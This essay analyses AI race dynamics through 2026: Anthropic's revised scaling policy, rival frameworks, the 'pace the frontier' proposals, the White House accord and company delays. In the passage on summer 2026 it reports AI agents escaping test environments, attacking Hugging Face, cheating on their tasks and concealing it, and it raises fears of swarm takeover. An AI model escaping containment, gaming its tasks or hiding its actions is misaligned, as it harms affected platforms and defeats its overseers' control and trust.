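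Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections as its own commitment. It had also promised that, for more dangerous models, its security would be good enough to stop hostile states from stealing the weights, but the new version makes this a recommendation to the industry. In exchange, Anthropic promised a public risk report every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

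Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in an interview quoted by Futurism that he didn't feel it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one company paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to what its rivals might do if it paused.

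Anthropic had reasons besides competition for changing its rule. It had found it hard to tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that doesn't prove they are dangerous, and laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are released before the results are in. The old rule also gave Anthropic a motive to decide that a model was still below the threshold, because deciding that it had passed could trigger a pause.

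Appendix A of the new policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead in developing "highly capable" AI | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it thinks its lead is significant |
| All competitors at that level have strong safety measures | To match or exceed them | Yes, until it can |
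| A competitor has a better safeguard that costs no more to copy | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The third row puts the race to the top in writing, but it covers only improvements that Anthropic can feasibly copy. The table has no row for a close race against a careless rival, where a multipolar trap does the most damage. Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause in other cases. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps the three situations and adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" outside them, without committing it to pause.

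The first row may soon matter. "Highly capable" roughly means able to replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or to double the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors it had met this threshold, judging by the models it expected to build rather than those it already had. The promise to delay also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month.

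### What rivals' frameworks say about rivals

Before Anthropic dropped its promise, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks that let their safeguards depend on what competitors did. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version describes its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. OpenAI's April 2025 version lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and determine that it won't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the rival.

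Both versions came out after Anthropic had broadened its own exception in October 2024. If its rivals were copying its thresholds, they may have copied the exception too, though they had their own commercial reasons to want one.

Under its rule, OpenAI starts with the stricter safeguards and may relax them if a rival behaves badly. Under Anthropic's new rule, as Williams and Freund explain, the company starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them only if it has a clear lead or other companies strengthen theirs too. Two evenly matched companies would both stay strict if they followed OpenAI's rule, but if they followed Anthropic's, each could wait indefinitely for the other to strengthen its safeguards first.

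### Has Anthropic made the race worse?

Critics have long argued that Anthropic adds to the competition it warns about. By some measures, its Claude 3 was the most capable model on the market in March 2024, which gave OpenAI and Google another company to beat. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, an extra team usually makes a disaster more likely.

Amodei replies that Anthropic reduces the overall risk compared with a world in which it didn't exist. The launch of ChatGPT is good evidence that a race would have started without Anthropic, but not of how fast it would have gone. Amodei also says that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz uses this against him, arguing that a company in second place could have some of the same influence while speeding the others up less. Leading is justified only if the extra influence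 outweighs the extra speed. Amodei points to Anthropic's track record, including times when it gave up revenue or part of its lead, but nobody has measured either effect.

Mowshowitz mainly objects that the safety standard Anthropic sets is "woefully inadequate". If so, rivals that match it will still be unsafe, and the race will get them to dangerous AI sooner. Anthropic's D+ for its plans on existential risks gives the objection some support.

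Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". If so, spreading good practice could prevent most of the danger. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that good engineering and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. If he is right, companies need time to solve problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. The race to the top has so far spread frameworks and filters, but it has not led to delays.

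The dropped promise drew the angriest criticism. The LessWrong post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on the dangers of AI, as saying he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the RSP. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if others didn't make similar commitments. But he admitted that people could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

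Williams and Freund blame Anthropic for not correcting that impression. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more about their risks. Still, Williams and Freund had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't have kept.

As condition 4 predicts, a company that had tried to hold itself to a stricter standard gave it up because its rivals might not follow. This does not by itself confirm the trap, because a company that simply wanted to keep selling its models would give the same explanation. Anthropic also left its existing protections in place and lowered only the standard it had promised for future, more dangerous models.

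### When would a lone pause backfire?

Anthropic argues in its defence that if one company paused, it would only hand the lead to a less careful one. That depends on how likely the company is to lose its lead and how much worse its successor would be.

Suppose the leading company has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it presses on and a 4 percent chance if it pauses first, while a rival that took over the lead would have a 12 percent chance. The pause reduces the overall risk unless it is more than 75 percent likely to cost the company its lead. If the rival's chance of causing a catastrophe is 30 percent, the pause increases the overall risk once the likelihood of losing the lead passes about 23 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the defence needs a competitor that is a good deal more dangerous as well as close behind.

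Anthropic's research institute warned, in a passage quoted in a discussion of *When AI Builds Itself*, that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up". One reader reasonably asked which actors Anthropic meant. In the Future of Life Institute's safety ratings, OpenAI was not far below Anthropic. DeepSeek was far below, but a company further behind in capability would need a longer pause to catch up.

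The defence also assumes that rivals wouldn't slow down in response to a pause, but in Gan's model they partly do. A pause might also persuade governments to act. In 2024 Amodei told Perrigo that if safe AI proved nearly impossible, he would want to warn officials of a "clear and present danger", but that such a warning wouldn't yet be credible. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal, and a company that gives up revenue is more convincing than one that publishes a worrying report and carries on.

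Not every pause makes a company lose its lead. Semafor reported in February that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow development alone without help from regulators. On 30 November Anthropic nevertheless delayed the release of its latest model by six weeks to work on security, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Delaying a release sets a company back much less than halting development, because it can keep doing research in the meantime. The argument against pausing alone is therefore much weaker for a delay of a few weeks before a launch than for a long halt in development.

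## Leaders say they want a slower pace: have their companies slowed down?

In February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman wrote in "Planning for AGI and beyond" that the most advanced developers might at some point need to "agree to limit the rate of growth of compute", the computing power they use to train new models. But when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, he called it "legit invigorating to have a new competitor" and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

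Elon Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He founded a competing company, xAI, the same month. When he presented xAI that July, he said he would "press pause" on superintelligence if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic, so xAI would build AI too.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, told *Time* in January 2023 that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". In August 2025 he told the *Guardian* that if he'd had his way, AI would have stayed "in the lab for longer". But in April 2024, asked about a $100 billion computer that Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning, he said Google was "investing more than that over time". Mark Zuckerberg has said the least against racing. On a podcast in September 2025, he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion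 dollars would be unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side", meaning the risk of building too slowly.

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said a somewhat slower pace would be good but would require coordination. Dario Amodei blamed the speed on foreign adversaries. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the contest would be "between me and Demis", and he was confident the two of them could work that out. By February, Semafor reported, both men had suggested that no company could slow down alone.

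Days after Davos, Amodei published the essay "The Adolescence of Technology". In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. Quartz noted that Amodei used the word "trap" for the trillions of dollars at stake. By June he was arguing that the government should be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

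Leaders can dislike a race and still try to win it, just as the fish farmer who unplugs his filter may sincerely wish that everyone filtered. So these quotations support condition 1, that the companies would prefer a slower race, but only to the extent that we believe the speakers.

### The turn of 2026

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a joint statement that 1,171 of them have signed. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

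The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing such tools themselves before the government got involved.

That summer OpenAI lost control of a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, which Martin wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the agents were trying to cheat on their assigned tasks and concealed what they were doing. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small.

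On 6 September Pachocki published an essay, "An Alien Mind". He wrote that no company had solved monitoring or alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing) well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He also promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *An Alien Mind*). But OpenAI reported the same day that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). OpenAI also announced that it had built an "automated research intern".

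Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two days later. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and publicly supported Coxon. Hubinger thought the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

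In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first is that since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is his fear that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet. He still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

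He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside safety assessors lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

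According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the essay came out at 10 a.m. in Washington, and Musk posted "Dario is right" within an hour. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. "that we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that "the direction is correct", though the details needed working through. The timeline doesn't mention Zuckerberg. Meta's position is hard to determine, because three of its senior AI people had signed the July statement and Zuckerberg later spoke in favor of audits.

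### What stands in the way

An agreement between competitors to hold back their products looks a lot like a cartel, whatever its purpose. Amodei therefore asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let rivals discuss safety. The European Union has no similar waiver to offer because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004, as Constantin notes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). Its only later guidance of this kind covers sustainability. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). That is true of work OpenAI does alone, but an agreement with rivals to slow down could still break antitrust law.

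Verification should be easier between American companies than between countries. Embedded evaluators would get desks, badges and company laptops, and Anthropic's may publish what they find. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy causes pacing to collapse between firms that both want it, so a credible outsider inside each company could matter a great deal. One useful disclosure came in November, when METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. But rivals can read that report too, and it may frighten them into speeding up.

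Companies would also have to agree on what "slow" means. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that in October Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals the industry had discussed. A month later, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), Pachocki suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity gives companies a number to negotiate over, but it mostly reflects the first stage of training, so a company could stay within the limit and still use later training to make its model much better at hacking or AI research.

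Investors also discourage a slowdown. AI stocks fell in the week after the September endorsements, and Martin expects the market's reaction to be a strong incentive against slowing down, even for leaders who sincerely want to.

The largest obstacle to slowing down is China. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "because the Chinese won't pause." If China pulled ahead in AI, he added, "nothing else matters". David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. Anthropic reasons about rival companies in the same way when it explains why it can't pause alone.

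Bessent fears that China would use an American pause to overtake the United States. Huxiu's commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* ("We can't let Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI scare us", 2026) raises the opposite fear, that America would use a joint pause to stay ahead. It calls a slowdown an "asymmetric brake" and argues that a country that is behind can never catch up if everyone slows down, and that international standards would write the leader's position into law.

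Amodei accepts part of Bessent's case. He writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the LessWrong user StanislavKrym (2026) quotes his estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But Amodei also hopes that slowing down will allow "an extra year or two" for safety research. By his own figures, American companies can't safely slow down that much by themselves unless their lead grows. Export controls on chips, which he supports, might lengthen it. Otherwise his plan depends on an agreement with China, which he expects to be the hardest part.

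In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project draws the opposite lesson from the same short lead. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then wants the government to negotiate a deal. If China refused, the companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing. China and the United States have at least agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

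### What the companies did next

OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators on the same day that Amodei proposed doing so at Anthropic. Anthropic reached its agreement with METR in October and has begun working with evaluators. OpenAI's promise is the best example so far of one company's safety practice spreading to a rival, although giving outside evaluators access doesn't by itself slow a company down.

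OpenAI has also made sacrifices. It paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face incident. In September, after an agent had escaped from a training environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models, which it said came "at a real competitive cost". Altman also announced that OpenAI wouldn't list its shares in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Its main rival, Anthropic, which had called most loudly for restraint, went ahead with a record-breaking listing in November.

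On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Zuckerberg spoke of the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. The promises are voluntary, Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, although the White House was considering giving them legal force.

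Reuters reported in December that the accord now has deadlines: the companies must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

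The companies kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI followed within days with GPT-6.2 Astra, about ten weeks after the first GPT-6 Astra. That month, Musk predicted that his company's Grok 5 would pass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months. Amodei had warned that progress would "still seem fast" under pacing, so a new model doesn't break his promise. But an outsider comparing release dates would see little sign of a change.

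The biggest sacrifice was the delay of at least six weeks that Anthropic announced on 30 November. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January, which holds up the next model's development as well as its launch. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if the company's safety and security weren't good enough by January. Anthropic moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

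Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, points out that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. The shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, which suggests that a delay of this size doesn't frighten investors, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

Anthropic also promised that after training each model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using the model for research to make future models more capable. In the same essay, Amodei recommended that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

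| Step | Rivals' response by 5 December |
|---|---|
| Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators | OpenAI promised to match it the same day |
| OpenAI postpones its share listing | Anthropic listed in November |
| OpenAI pauses training and testing of its strongest models | No known match |
| Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks | No known match |
| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait | No known match |

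Rivals had only five days to respond to Anthropic's last two steps. There is no good evidence that any company sped up to exploit a rival's restraint, though a company that did so would be unlikely to announce it.

### Is 14 days worth anything?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day promise almost too inadequate for words. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, when the only sensible thing is to stop. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. If it takes six more generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, six waits of 14 days would give humanity 84 more days.

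Even 84 days overstates the delay, as Häggström realises, because Anthropic can keep working with its older models during each wait. If a new model makes research 25 percent faster than the previous one, 14 days of work with the old model would take 11.2 days with the new one, so each wait would set Anthropic back by less than three days. By Häggström's method, waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 360 to 540 days over six generations. That is roughly the extra year Amodei hopes for, but work with older models during the waits would reduce this delay too.

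Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a "first small step" that Anthropic may lengthen. He argues that even a short delay prevents a new model from starting on its successor immediately. He rejects Häggström's wish to stop altogether as "infeasible and undesirable", saying that authoritarian states might then build AI first, that the world would lose great benefits, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

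### OpenAI's proposal

On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argued that cautious companies need common rules so that others don't leave them behind, and said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

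Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. They also praised competition for driving progress and called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". That is a reasonable position, but a company can easily hold it while still racing its competitors.

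### Trapped, lobbying or trying to win?

Martin thinks the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Amodei's position fits this well, since he will do 14 days alone but wants the law to make everyone do 60 to 90.

A trapped company could still do more than Anthropic has done. Irving (2026), *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a conditional pause, in which one company stops its capability research, moves the staff to safety and products, and starts again if no rival follows. The company would risk only the time it spent waiting, and it would find out whether its rivals meant it when they said they wanted a slower pace. Anthropic instead tied the length of its delay to its own progress on security, so its rivals can't prolong the delay by joining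 in.

Sacks offered a more cynical explanation on the evening of the September endorsements. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (rules that favour established companies) "or an election-season psyop". The timing gave his explanation some support, since the midterm elections were 51 days away and legislators were demanding action. Berkowitz thought the companies might be trying to avoid a crackdown whose terms they didn't control. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wants stricter rules, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states.

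This explanation fits OpenAI's lobbying better than Amodei's proposals. In his November essay, Amodei argues that states should remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress and that complying with safety rules shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking favourable regulation would usually ask for the opposite. Expensive requirements could still hurt smaller competitors, so Anthropic might benefit without having planned it. By Sacks's own test, Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pause count in the companies' favour, since no law required either.

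The remaining possibility is that the leaders believe their own warnings and want to win anyway. Winning can even look like the responsible choice. Scott Alexander, whose essay popularised the multipolar trap, argued in autumn 2026 against careful companies stopping alone. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as preferring a mutual pause that includes governments, and failing that, a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If both fail, he wants those companies to get as far ahead as they can and use the lead for safety, according to Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that in practice people who simply want to dominate have the same plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks anyone who keeps building something that might kill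 everyone needs a very good reason.

OpenAI's behaviour in September fits this explanation best. Pachocki called for extreme caution while OpenAI celebrated automating its own research. He is counting on automated researchers to solve alignment. A leader who thinks this way has reasons both to slow down and to hurry, and can act on both in the same week.

Seeing how the companies respond to a strict limit that binds all of them would help settle the question, but nobody has yet presented them with one.
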